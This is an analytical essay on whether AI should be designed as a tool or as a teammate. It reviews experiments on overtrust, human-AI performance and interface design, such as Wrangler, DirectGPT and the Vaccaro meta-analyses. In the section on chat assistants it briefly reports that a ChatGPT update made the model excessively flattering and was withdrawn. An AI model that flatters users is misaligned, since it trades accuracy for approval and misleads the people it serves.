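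*Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes two more experiments with 400 participants each. In one, people screened venture capital proposals, and in the other they moderated online content. According to the accompanying paper's title, presenting AI as a teammate induces "social loafing", the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. The second experiment also varied how accountable people were for their decisions, to test whether accountability reduces the loafing. The data description doesn't give effect sizes, so the effects are hard to weigh against the null results.

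### Overtrust in plain aids

People also over-rely on machines that nobody has called a teammate. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported on a simulated flight task in which some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Participants without the computer monitored better, because those who had it missed events it failed to flag. Those who had it also followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted them. The computer was plain automation, much like the supertools Shneiderman recommends.

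More recently, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Harvard's D3 Institute discusses it as a case of over-reliance. Recruiters with a better AI judged job applications less accurately than recruiters with a weaker one, because they put in less effort and were more likely to accept its recommendations. The AI's reliability caused the problem without a humanlike design. Drivers who stopped watching the road while using Tesla's Autopilot are a more dangerous example.

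A study of factory-style inspection shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin asked people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others believed that a robot had already checked the boards. Those working alone found about four in five defects, compared with about three in five for those working with the robot, according to the British Psychological Society. Both groups spent about the same time searching and said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Those working with the robot may have looked at the images without paying full attention.

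Kathleen Richardson, an ethicist at De Montfort University who was not involved in the study, blamed the result partly on people seeing robots as colleagues. In the same comments, quoted by SHRM, she also said that workers have always let a tool do what they think it can do. That second explanation is enough to account for the result. The study compared people who had a robot with people who had none, so it can't show whether the result would have changed if the researchers had called the robot a scanner.

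Michael Rayo argues in McCarthy's forum that "tool" is a dangerous word too, because it hides how a machine affects people's thinking once it starts drawing conclusions for them. Someone who thinks of a diagnostic program as a kind of hammer may not notice that it has already influenced their diagnosis.

### Social habits, whatever the label

Christopher Miller replies to Shneiderman that designers cannot prevent people from treating machines as teammates. He thinks researchers should at least permit the idea "because human users do!" He blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but he is more likely to blame a computer or robot that does something harmful while working with him. McCarthy agrees and cites experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass in which people were polite even to very basic computer interfaces.

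Hoffmann's results are a problem for this reply, at least in its broad form. Participants read a description of an AI teammate and still rated it close to the tool end of the scale. However, people can be polite to a machine without thinking of it as a partner, and Miller's evidence is mostly about behaviour, while Hoffmann measured what people said. If the label does make little difference, Shneiderman has less reason to worry about it, and dropping it will achieve less than he hopes.

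Miller also says that only some conditions encourage people to treat machines as human, and that designers could use this knowledge. This makes design more important than the label. In a 2004 study, he and Parasuraman gave people an automated adviser for diagnosing engine faults. Users trusted it more and performed better when it was patient and did not interrupt them, and its good manners largely made up for lower reliability. People could therefore overtrust a less reliable system because it is polite, whether it is called a tool or a teammate.

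### A machine that admits its limits

Teaming researchers argue, more constructively, that a good team player would help people calibrate their trust. Klein and colleagues require a machine to warn its teammates when it is about to fail. In McCarthy's forum, Stephen Gilbert recommends that interfaces show an agent's plans, assumptions and reasoning, so that people can predict what it will do and how uncertain the result is. A tool that works silently, such as the autopilot that compensates for ice without telling the crew, does not give its user this information.

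*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting and finds that warnings about AI errors and biases reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions. A general warning is a fairly crude way to calibrate trust, though, because it applies equally to the AI's good and bad answers. Explanations can even make overtrust worse. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people who saw an AI's explanations sometimes deferred to it blindly.

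A warning about particular answers is more useful. Suppose the aid that gets 80 out of 100 questions right marks 25 of its answers as doubtful, and 10 of its 20 errors are among them. A person who checks those 25 and corrects the errors will get 90 right without checking the other 75. Shneiderman could include this feature in a supertool, since it needs only a coloured mark on the screen. The teaming researchers deserve credit for making it a requirement, but it works equally well whether the aid is called a tool or a teammate.

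It also depends on how well the machine can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Ten of the 75 unmarked answers in the example are wrong, and a person who has learned to rely on the marks may stop checking unmarked answers.

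## Does "teammate" hide better designs?

Shneiderman complains that the teammate metaphor leads designers to make the machine converse or give it a body or a job title, and that many never consider anything else. A designer who pictures the machine as a colleague could easily miss the simple idea of putting a coloured mark beside a doubtful answer, for example, because no human colleague communicates that way.

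Shneiderman wants designers to start from what computers have and people lack: sophisticated algorithms, huge databases, superhuman sensors, displays packed with information, and powerful effectors (the parts of a machine that act on the world). The Bloomberg Terminal, for which more than 300,000 people pay $20,000 a year, keeps its windows side by side in fixed places so traders know where to look. Clicking in one window brings up related data in the others. A human assistant would have to read out the same figures one after another. A heart scan that shows blood flow in false colours lets a cardiologist see at a glance what a colleague would need several sentences to describe.

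The argument that "teammate" hides better designs holds only if thinking of AI as a teammate leads designers to copy people, and if those copies work less well than what the designers would otherwise have made.

### Wings, wheels and Nass's fallacy

For the second claim, Shneiderman draws on Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), Mumford described an "obstacle of animism" that held inventors back until they could separate a job from the living creature that did it. Leonardo da Vinci designed flying machines with flapping wings, and as late as 1897 the French engineer Clément Ader built an aircraft shaped like a bat. The aeroplanes that eventually worked used fixed wings for lift and a separate engine for thrust, an arrangement no bird has. Mumford also pointed out that circular motion, one of the most useful in machinery, is rare in nature.

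Copying nature sometimes works, though. Neural networks, which most current AI systems use, began as a rough imitation of brain cells. Mumford would probably not have objected, since their designers kept a principle and dropped most of the biology.

Shneiderman gives the example of a robot for searching disaster sites. Its designers wanted it to describe what it was "seeing" in text messages to the operators, when a photo or video would have given them more detail, faster. He is right about one operator and one robot with a good connection. But an operator in charge of twenty robots can't watch twenty videos, and a short message that one robot may have found a survivor would help. Text also gets through a radio link too weak for video. The best design probably sends the message with the picture attached, and a designer could arrive at it by thinking of the robot as either a tool or a teammate.

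Shneiderman blames the habit of making machines imitate people partly on what he calls Nass's fallacy. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford showed in many experiments that people respond socially to computers that behave like people. The fallacy is to conclude that designers should therefore make machines social. That follows only if social machines work better than the alternatives, and Shneiderman says Nass's group did not consider whether other designs might do better.

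If people react socially even to plain machines, it does follow that designers should at least avoid making those machines rude. McCarthy recommends the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Error messages and supertools can both follow that advice without having a face or a name.

The first claim, about what designers do, is harder to test, and Shneiderman supports it with examples rather than experiments. Psychologists have good evidence that designers get stuck on sample designs. In a 1991 study by David Jansson and Steven Smith, engineers who saw one tended to copy its features, including flaws they had been told to avoid. But a drawing is much more specific than a word like "teammate". *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested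 metaphors for AI on users, not designers. People rated an AI agent more highly when the metaphor had promised less competence. This fits the warning by Groom and Nass, which Shneiderman quotes, that people react badly when a supposed teammate disappoints them. To learn about designers, researchers could give several design teams the same brief, with "tool" in some copies and "teammate" in others, and let users try the results.

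### Bob, Clippy and the robots

Most of his examples are commercial failures. Postal Buddy was a kiosk that sold stamps and handled changes of address in the early 1990s. The US Postal Service had planned thousands of them but cancelled the contract in 1993. Microsoft Bob (1995) replaced the computer desktop with a cartoon house in which animated characters offered help, and Microsoft dropped it within about a year. Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, interrupted people to say they seemed to be writing a letter. Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and later removed it.

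All of these products had other problems. Postal Buddy sold things that post offices already sold. Bob needed more memory than many home computers had, and a few months after its release, Windows 95 made the ordinary desktop easier to use.

Clippy is the most interesting case because it failed at being social. Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft had built a prototype that used people's actions to estimate their goals and how likely they were to want help. The version in Office used simpler rules and kept no lasting record of the user, so it kept offering the same help to people who had already refused it, which would be a fault in a human assistant too.

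Nass drew this lesson in a 2010 book, where he described a version of Clippy that sided with the user. When its help was no use, it acted angry and offered to complain to Microsoft. He reported that people liked it much better. His demonstration answers the complaint that people hated Clippy, but it didn't measure whether anyone wrote a better letter, so an ordinary help menu might still have served them better.

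The robots have the same mixed record. SoftBank stopped making Pepper, a humanoid robot that greeted customers in shops, in 2020 after producing about 27,000. This fits Shneiderman's preference for appliances such as the robot vacuum cleaner. But iRobot, which makes the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after losing ground to cheaper competitors. Robots can sell poorly for reasons unrelated to whether they have faces, so Pepper's poor sales are weak evidence against giving robots faces.

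Shneiderman also chose which products to list. Satellite navigation speaks in a human voice, which lets drivers keep their eyes on the road. By 2023 Amazon had sold more than 500 million devices with Alexa, an assistant that has a woman's name and answers questions aloud, although the business reportedly lost billions of dollars. A fair test would take every product of one kind, such as all the self-service kiosks of the 1990s, and compare how the humanlike and plain ones did. His list does show that a friendly character won't make a product succeed if people don't need it.

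### Hundreds of millions of people chat

Chat assistants are the hardest counterexample. People type to ChatGPT in ordinary sentences, it answers in the first person, and they can correct it as they would a colleague. A designer who had taken Shneiderman's advice literally might never have built it, yet OpenAI reported in February 2026 that more than 900 million people were using it every week.

The history before ChatGPT makes this more awkward for him. OpenAI had offered earlier models of the same family since 2020, and by late 2021 anyone could sign up and use a web page where the model continued whatever text they typed. Relatively few people did. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, drew a million users within five days. It was free and OpenAI had trained it to hold a dialogue, so the conversational interface was not the only change, but the conversation seems to have helped a great deal.

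Adoption on this scale shows that many people find a product useful enough to return to, but not that conversation is the best way to use the model. Nobody offered the public the same model at the same price with a different interface. People may also like a design that serves them badly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, which it had released partly because users in its tests liked it.

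Large numbers of users don't show that people treat the machine as a partner, either. Chatterji and colleagues, a group of economists and OpenAI staff, classified a large sample of messages for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations, while only about 2 per cent of messages dealt with relationships and personal reflection. Most people seem to use the humanlike interface mostly for ordinary tasks.

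One small experiment compared chat with a more tool-like interface to the same kind of model. Masson and colleagues (2024) built *DirectGPT*, in which people select the sentence, line of code or part of a drawing to change and then give a short instruction. Twelve people edited text, code and images with both DirectGPT and ChatGPT. With DirectGPT they were 50 per cent faster and wrote half as many prompts, and the prompts were 72 per cent shorter. The researchers tested their own system on editing tasks, where pointing has an advantage, so the result is weak evidence about asking for advice or a first draft. It does support Shneiderman's concern, because the conversational design had hidden a quicker one.

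Companies have moved the same way. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI both added a panel beside the conversation for the document or program the user is working on. OpenAI's version lets people edit the text directly or highlight the part they want changed. These products are still conversational, so they are close to what Shneiderman calls a combined design.

### Cleaning a table with Wrangler

The computer scientist Jeffrey Heer had been building designs of this kind for years. Heer (2019), in *Agency plus Automation*, argues that researchers who concentrate on fully automatic methods give up "a promising design space" in which software enriches people's intellectual work without replacing it. One of his examples is Wrangler, a program for tidying up messy data before analysis. Kandel, Paepcke and colleagues (2011), in *Wrangler*, a paper Heer co-wrote, follow an analyst who has downloaded a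 file of American crime rates. The file contains blank lines, and each state's name appears only in a heading, such as "Reported crime in Alaska", above five years of figures. She proceeds as follows:

1. She pastes in the file. Wrangler splits it into rows and columns and lists each change in a history, where she can edit or undo it.
2. She selects two blank rows. Wrangler suggests several operations, such as deleting those two rows or deleting every blank row. As she moves through the suggestions, the rows that each one would delete turn red in the table. She accepts the second.
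3. She selects the word "Alaska". Wrangler first interprets this as characters 18 to 24 of the line. When she also selects "Arizona" further down, it suggests extracting whatever follows the word "in". The state names appear in yellow as a preview, and she accepts them as a new column.
4. A grey bar above the new column shows that many cells are empty. She clicks it and chooses to fill each cell with the name above it.
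5. She selects the text of the old headings to get rid of them, but none of the suggestions is a deletion. She picks "delete" from a menu, and Wrangler moves deletions up its list.

A final command arranges the figures in a grid of states by years. The history is now a nine-line script that she can run on similar files or give to a colleague to check.

Wrangler uses two of the capabilities on Shneiderman's list, sophisticated algorithms and a display packed with information. It works out the rule from two examples, searches many possible operations and shows their effects on the whole table. The analyst never has to put the rule into words. In a controlled study, people specified the changes significantly faster with Wrangler than with Excel.

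Users did not always want more initiative from the software. According to the slides for Heer's 2018 talk *Agency + Automation*, they liked suggestions that responded to something they had done, but often ignored Wrangler's unprompted ones. Accuracy may be part of the reason. In tests for *Proactive Wrangler* (2011), the unprompted suggestions included the right step for 53 per cent of the steps in an ideal clean-up, and the right step was ranked first in 77 per cent of those cases. The first suggestion would therefore be right for about two steps in five.

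Heer's second example, Voyager, suggests charts related to the one an analyst is looking at. People using it saw more than four times as many combinations of variables as they did with existing tools. One user worried that the suggestions were so good that "I start thinking less", the same problem of lost practice that Andrada raised about navigation apps.

Heer's work supports Shneiderman's claim that tool-like designs can be very good. It gives less support to the claim that the teammate metaphor hinders such designs, because Heer uses the language of teaming research himself. His slides call the approach "principled human-AI collaboration" and recommend ways for the "agent" and the user to refine results together. He also drew on design principles that Horvitz published in 1999. Partnership language evidently did not stop either of them from thinking about previews, menus and undo buttons.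 The experiment compared Wrangler with Excel, so it could not show whether Wrangler would beat a good conversational assistant.

### Whose work the word hides

Heer complains that enthusiasts for automation ignore the human labour that keeps supposedly automatic services running. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, makes this his main objection to calling AI a collaborator. He asks whose labour "collaboration" refers to. With a chisel or ordinary software, he says, the credit belongs to the people who make the tool and the people who use it. Most AI systems also depend on a third group, the people who label the examples the system learns from. He cites a *Time* investigation that found Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour to label material for ChatGPT's safety filters, work that left many of them with lasting mental health problems.

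Sarkar argues that crediting the machine as a collaborator takes credit away from these workers and can also make the product worse. He describes interviews with AI developers whose data came from radiologists, farmers and wildlife patrollers. The developers treated these experts as careless suppliers of data and tried to improve their output with surveillance and penalties, which left less room for the experts' subtler judgments.

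Sarkar admits that people who speak of human-AI collaboration mean well, since they want an alternative to stories in which machines replace everyone. He is harsher about the word "supertool", asking why anyone needs a special term to separate AI from a hammer. He suspects that people are proud of machines that seem to resemble them. He and Shneiderman both reject "teammate" but disagree about what to say instead.

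Changing the word would probably do little for the data workers. Sarkar's own history of hidden labour includes sugar and coffee, which nobody called collaborators. Buyers ignored the plantation workers because they were far away, and a company can keep its labellers just as invisible while selling a "tool". Sarkar concedes that changing the terminology won't solve the problem and says only that researchers can stop making it worse. Fair pay and published information about who produced the data would help more, and a company can provide both whatever it calls the product.

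### Good teamwork without imitation

Many teaming researchers agree with Shneiderman that copying people is a poor way to design a machine. In a passage that McCarthy quotes, Elizabeth Phillips and colleagues, who compared robots with working dogs, call full imitation of humans "somewhat misguided" because it ignores the skills that only robots can bring to a team. The interdependence analysis by Johnson and colleagues also requires designers to list what each party can and can't do for every subtask, so a careful designer would notice that the robot has a heat sensor and the operator does not.

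They add that the metaphor can prompt designers to ask useful questions they might otherwise skip. McCarthy's examples include how team members signal what they are about to do, and how trust grows or fades. Someone designing a pill dispenser as an appliance might give it only an alarm. Christopher Miller and colleagues treated medication reminders as a matter of etiquette, and in 2004 produced a model of when and how a machine should interrupt someone. A good reminder still wouldn't look like a nurse, but it might wait until the person has finished a phone call.

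## What experiments on people working with AI show

Experiments can show whether a pill dispenser works better with only an alarm or with polite behavior as well. They can't settle the whole dispute, because someone has to be responsible for mistakes, however rare they are. But if people reliably did better work with one kind of design, supporters of the other would need a strong reason to keep recommending it.

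Two groups of researchers have run most of the relevant experiments. Teaming researchers have often given a machine a role that a person would otherwise fill and compared the mixed team with an all-human one. Researchers who study AI assistance have mostly compared people who have AI with people who don't.

### The synthetic pilot

In 2022, O'Neill, McNeese, Amy Barron and Beau Schelble published a review of the first kind of research. They included only studies that reported data and used a machine that met their definition of a teammate. The definition excluded programs that only made recommendations, which put the threshold at about level 5 of the ten-level scale, where the computer acts once a person approves.

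In most of the 76 studies that qualified, volunteers worked with software on simulated tasks such as flying drones, searching for disaster victims or delivering coloured blocks in a set order. When researchers compared these mixed teams with all-human ones, the all-human teams generally did better. The machines all predate ChatGPT, and many could exchange only simple messages.

McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and Christopher Myers ran one of the best-known of these experiments, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018). They used a drone simulator that also appears in *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*. A pilot, a photographer and a navigator must work together to photograph as many ground targets as they can in 40-minute missions. The navigator tells the pilot the height and speed limits near each target. The pilot and photographer agree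 on settings that suit the camera, and the photographer tells the others when the picture is good enough to move on.

The researchers compared three kinds of crew, with ten crews of each kind:

- In the synthetic crews, two volunteers worked with a software pilot that communicated by text chat.
- In the control crews, a third volunteer with no experience was the pilot.
- In the experimenter crews, the pilot was a member of the research team who knew the job well.

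The researchers scored each crew's overall mission performance and how efficiently it dealt with each target. They also recorded the messages and tested each crew's shared awareness of the situation by introducing unexpected problems that the crew had to notice and solve together.

The synthetic crews did about as well as the control crews on the mission as a whole but processed targets less efficiently. The experimenter crews did best on the other measures. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a research review, reports that mixed teams score significantly lower than human teams on shared awareness. It attributes this to synthetic agents' poor anticipation, especially when something unexpected happens. A good human pilot, for example, tells the photographer about a change of speed before being asked.

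The result is encouraging for a 2018 program, but "about as well" is a weak finding because a study with ten crews of each kind can reliably detect only very large differences. The control crews were also easier to match because their pilots were beginners.

Shneiderman could object that the experiment kept crew roles designed for people, and that the software had to chat only because it filled one of them. A tele-bot might not need a pilot's seat. The navigator could enter the route and the limits, an autopilot could fly the aircraft, and the photographer could adjust the height with a slider. Nobody would then have to anticipate a pilot's questions. The researchers had no reason to include that design because they wanted to learn about mixed teams, but without it the experiment can't show whether a synthetic pilot is a good idea.

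### Better than the person, worse than the machine

The larger body of research deals with AI assistance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, so researchers can compare results from a test of accuracy with results from a test of writing quality. People with AI did better than people without it, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone.

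But people working with AI did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A study of fake hotel reviews shows how both results can be true. People working alone correctly judged 55 per cent of the reviews, and the AI judged 73 per cent correctly. People who saw the AI's answers got 69 per cent, which was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. The 4-point drop would occur if, for example, people overruled the AI on 20 of 100 reviews, correcting 8 errors and introducing 12.

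The same researchers also gave people this kind of help with identifying birds. People alone scored 81 per cent, the AI alone scored 73, and the two together scored 90. The pattern held across the experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when it is wrong.

| Experiments | How the combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
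|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from a fixed set of options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (writing, drawing and other open-ended work) | +0.19, not reliably different from zero |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |

The gap between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant, although only about 10 per cent of the results came from creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit people working with AI because they mix inspiration with routine filling-in that AI can do.

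The average system in these experiments was a success by Shneiderman's definition of a supertool, because people did better with it than without it, but it failed Woods's standard that person and machine together should do better than either alone.

I doubt these results should reassure or worry either side much, because most of the experiments tested a design that neither recommends. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision. Woods criticized much the same arrangement in 1985. O'Neill and colleagues would not count a machine that only makes recommendations as a team member, and Shneiderman wants people to steer the work throughout instead of judging a finished answer.

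Both sides would prefer to divide the work between people and AI. Shneiderman goes through the camera function by function, and Johnson and colleagues go through a rescue mission subtask by subtask. Only 3 of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either alone, with an effect size of 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

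The same team has since updated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find, read and code the studies, and the October 2026 edition covers 420 papers. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than the better of people alone or AI alone. Excluding outliers reduces this loss to 0.20.

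Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where the two divided the work. This only weakly supports the view both camps share, because those experiments may have differed in other ways, and the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, whereas explanations had made no significant difference in 2024.

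Humans checked the AI agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so its findings apply more to the models of a year or two ago than to current ones.

Neither camp wants to remove the person whenever the AI is better, though a reader who cares only about scores might draw that conclusion from both analyses. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and that in those jobs the useful comparison is between the combination and the person alone. But they note that most people who discuss the potential of combining humans and AI expect the combination to beat either one alone.

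### Chatbots and agents at work

The experiments in these analyses are often short and use tasks that volunteers have no stake in. Since 2025, researchers have also published large experiments closer to ordinary work.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, the employees developed ideas for new products, packaging or marketing in their own line of business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, and with or without a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Experts scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

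| | Quality, in standard deviations above a person alone without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 | 6% |
| Pair | +0.24 | 10% |
| Person with AI | +0.37 | 8% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15% |

In a day-long workshop, one person with AI did as well as two people without it. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose marketing ones, but with it the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. People with AI also reported a bigger rise in enthusiasm and energy during the day, though the workshop was too short to show whether the enthusiasm lasts. However, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, says that people often find work with an AI less meaningful and motivating than work with another person.

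Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can act as a "cybernetic teammate" because it supplied some of what a colleague would. In the table, AI added 0.37 to the work of a person working alone but only about 0.15 to a pair's. They reason that the difference, roughly 60 per cent of the solo gain, probably came from AI doing what a human partner does, though they call this estimate indicative.

The experiment is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but it doesn't show that the assistant was a teammate. A spreadsheet could let one accountant do the work of two, and add less to a pair who already checked each other's sums, without being a colleague. The participants used an ordinary chat assistant that waited for their prompts, so Shneiderman could equally cite the result as support for supertools.

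The experiment also did not test proposals written by AI alone. Many participants kept more than 75 per cent of the AI's text in their final proposal, so the model might have done nearly as well without them. People contributed something when choosing between ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five initial ideas about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for individuals and pairs using AI. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved, and four of its employees are co-authors, though the researchers say they kept full intellectual independence.

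In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested a more active machine. They recruited 2,234 people online to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and randomly paired each with another person or with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had a shared screen and a chat window. The agent could see the whole screen, write and edit text, choose or generate pictures, and send messages. The software prompted the agent every ten seconds to act or wait, so it could take the initiative, but it could not submit an ad.

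People paired with the agent produced 50 per cent more ads each. Human judges rated their text higher and their pictures lower, and their ads were more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Ads made with the agent and those made without it performed about equally well.

The 50 per cent figure is per person, so the human pairs, with two people each, made more ads in total. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each ad, which probably slowed them down. Because no one worked alone, the experiment can't show how much the agent added.

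How people worked is more relevant to the dispute. People with an AI partner sent 56 per cent more messages and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. More of their messages concerned the task, and fewer were friendly or emotional. The researchers had not told participants whether their partner was an AI, but 94.5 per cent of those with an AI partner recognized it as one.

Among people with an AI partner, those who mostly discussed the task tended to make better ads, and those who sent more friendly messages tended to make worse ones. Human pairs made more ads when they were friendlier. Shneiderman might read this as a reason not to treat a machine like a person, but teaming researchers don't recommend treating it like one either. The people in this experiment also gave instructions to a partner that shared their workspace, which is much of what teaming researchers mean by directability.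 The style of conversation may not have caused the difference in quality. Ju and Aral sometimes write as though task-focused messages produced the better ads, but they did not assign anyone a style of conversation, and they acknowledge that the analysis is correlational. People who were good at the job may have had more to say about it.

In a 2025 trial, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks on projects they knew well and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. METR reported in February 2026 that newer tools were probably speeding developers up, but it could not reliably measure by how much, partly because many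 developers no longer wanted to take on tasks that they might have to do without AI.

### The comparison the two camps need

METR's difficulty will affect anyone who compares work with and without AI. It would not affect a comparison between two AI designs, because every participant would have AI. The dispute over tools and teammates calls for that second kind of comparison. The three workplace trials all compared work with and without AI, and none compared two ways of presenting the same model.

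Twelve people edited faster by pointing at things in DirectGPT than by chatting with the same kind of model. In the Turkish school, two programs built on one model had very different effects on exam scores. In a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel had people develop ideas with a language model that either rewrote the idea or helped the person improve it with suggestions or questions. Both versions led to better ideas, but the rewriting version also made the ideas more alike and left people feeling that the ideas were less their own.

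Maier and colleagues held the model fixed and varied how it worked with people, but the two versions don't match the tool and teammate camps. One version left the person in charge but asked questions, as a good colleague would. The other rewrote the idea, which took over the work even though it was more like a machine that takes an input and returns a result.

Another approach is to vary how much the machine does. In the experiment behind *Teammates Instead of Tools*, each participant supervised four software agents that were looking for targets, using four modes. The agents left identification to the person, suggested an answer, marked the target for the person to approve, or marked it and went ahead unless the person changed it. All four modes could belong in one of Shneiderman's control centers, and a machine can be observable, predictable and easy to redirect in any of them, although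 the paper's title suggests that the machine turns from a tool into a teammate as it does more. According to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, giving an AI more autonomy neither helps nor harms consistently. The results depend on how people and machine share control, how smoothly responsibility passes between them, and whether the person can still follow what is happening.

An experiment to test the two camps' advice would need to put the same model, with the same data and permissions, in two different interfaces. The task could be to plan home visits for a team of nurses and change the plan during the day as nurses fall ill and patients cancel.

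| | Tool-like version | Teammate-like version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an action | The planner selects some visits and asks for options | The software may also propose a change when a nurse calls in sick |
| Communicating | A map, a timetable and sliders | The same display, with messages in both directions |
| Handling doubt | The software marks uncertain visits in yellow | It also explains what information is missing and asks for it |
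| Setting goals | The planner sets the balance between travel time and punctuality | The software may object if that balance leaves a patient without a visit |

In both versions the planner would make the final decision. The researchers would tell half the people in each group that they had a planning tool and the other half that they had a planning teammate, which would separate the effect of the design from the effect of the label. A third group would plan without AI, and the software would plan some days alone, so that the researchers could tell whether planners using either version did better than both planners without AI and the software alone.

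The researchers would measure performance by missed visits and travel time. They should also plant some errors, such as an out-of-date address, to see who catches them. Some days should be much harder than others, as in joint activity testing. A later session without the software would show whether planners had lost or gained skill. After a missed visit, the researchers could ask planners who was responsible.

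The experiment would be feasible with about 1,200 people, about half as many as Ju and Aral recruited. A simple comparison needs about 400 people with each interface to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two, and another 400 would work without AI. Testing whether the label matters more with one interface than with the other would require more people.

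The hard part would be making the comparison fair. Shneiderman's allies would probably build an irritating teammate, and teaming researchers might build a dull tool, so each camp should build its own interface with the same budget. The two camps should agree on the tasks and measures beforehand. Each would also need to build several versions, because a single design flaw, such as a badly drawn map, could otherwise decide the result.

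## Joint cognitive systems: designing the whole

A third group of researchers thinks designers should always treat the people and machines that do a piece of work as one unit and judge that unit by what it achieves. The planner and the software in the experiment above would share one score, because a patient only cares whether a nurse arrives on time. As McCarthy points out in his review, the idea is about four decades old, which makes it older than most of the argument over "teammate". Woods, who had developed it with the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel, set it out in 1985 while working at Westinghouse, which builds nuclear reactors.

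### What counts as a cognitive system

Woods defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses what it knows about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and change its actions. People obviously qualify, and he thought engineers were starting to build machines that did. He added a third type, a single system made up of a person and an artificial cognitive system.

Twenty years later, *Joint Cognitive Systems* (Hollnagel and Woods, 2005) gave a broader definition, in which a cognitive system can "modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is a measure of disorder, so such a system maintains order that would otherwise be lost. Linköping University describes a cognitive system more simply as one that can control what it does. The definition does not mention thoughts, so it covers most living things, organizations and some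 machines. A hammer clearly does not qualify, but a thermostat is a hard case because it controls the temperature without learning from doing so.

A joint cognitive system can include a machine that is not itself a cognitive system. Hollnagel and Woods count any artefact designed for a specific use, so a carpenter with a hammer is a joint cognitive system too. The case for studying the pair is therefore the same whether the machine is a tool or a teammate, but this also means that a designer can't use the concept to decide which of the two to build.

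### Why the pair is the unit

Woods treats the person and machine as a single unit mainly because nobody can predict their joint performance by examining each separately. He and Robert Sorkin modelled an automated monitor that raises alarms and a person who checks them. The pair's performance depended mainly on how readily the monitor raised an alarm, how busy the person was, and how the person chose what to check.

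For example, suppose a monitor tracks 1,000 patients, 10 of whom are about to have an emergency. The hospital can set it to sound an alarm on weak evidence or only on strong evidence.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that trigger an alarm | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 99 | 10 |
| Emergencies found by a nurse who can check every alarm | 9 | 7 |
| Emergencies found by a nurse who has time for 20 checks | About 2 | 7 |

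The busy nurse cannot tell which of the 108 alarms on the sensitive setting are real, so she or he finds about two emergencies in 20 checks. An engineer who tested only the monitor might choose the sensitive setting because it misses fewer patients. Whether that choice is right depends on the nurse's workload, which a test of the monitor alone does not measure.

Woods also wanted designers to find out what goes wrong in the existing work before they build anything. Operators often settle on one explanation too early. A machine that announces its own diagnosis might make this worse, whereas one that lists other possibilities could help. He also cited studies by James Alty and Mike Coombs of people seeking help from a university's computer advisers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for some facts and then handed over a solution, which often solved only part of the user's problem.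 In the better ones, the adviser and user shared control of the conversation and worked out together what the problem was.

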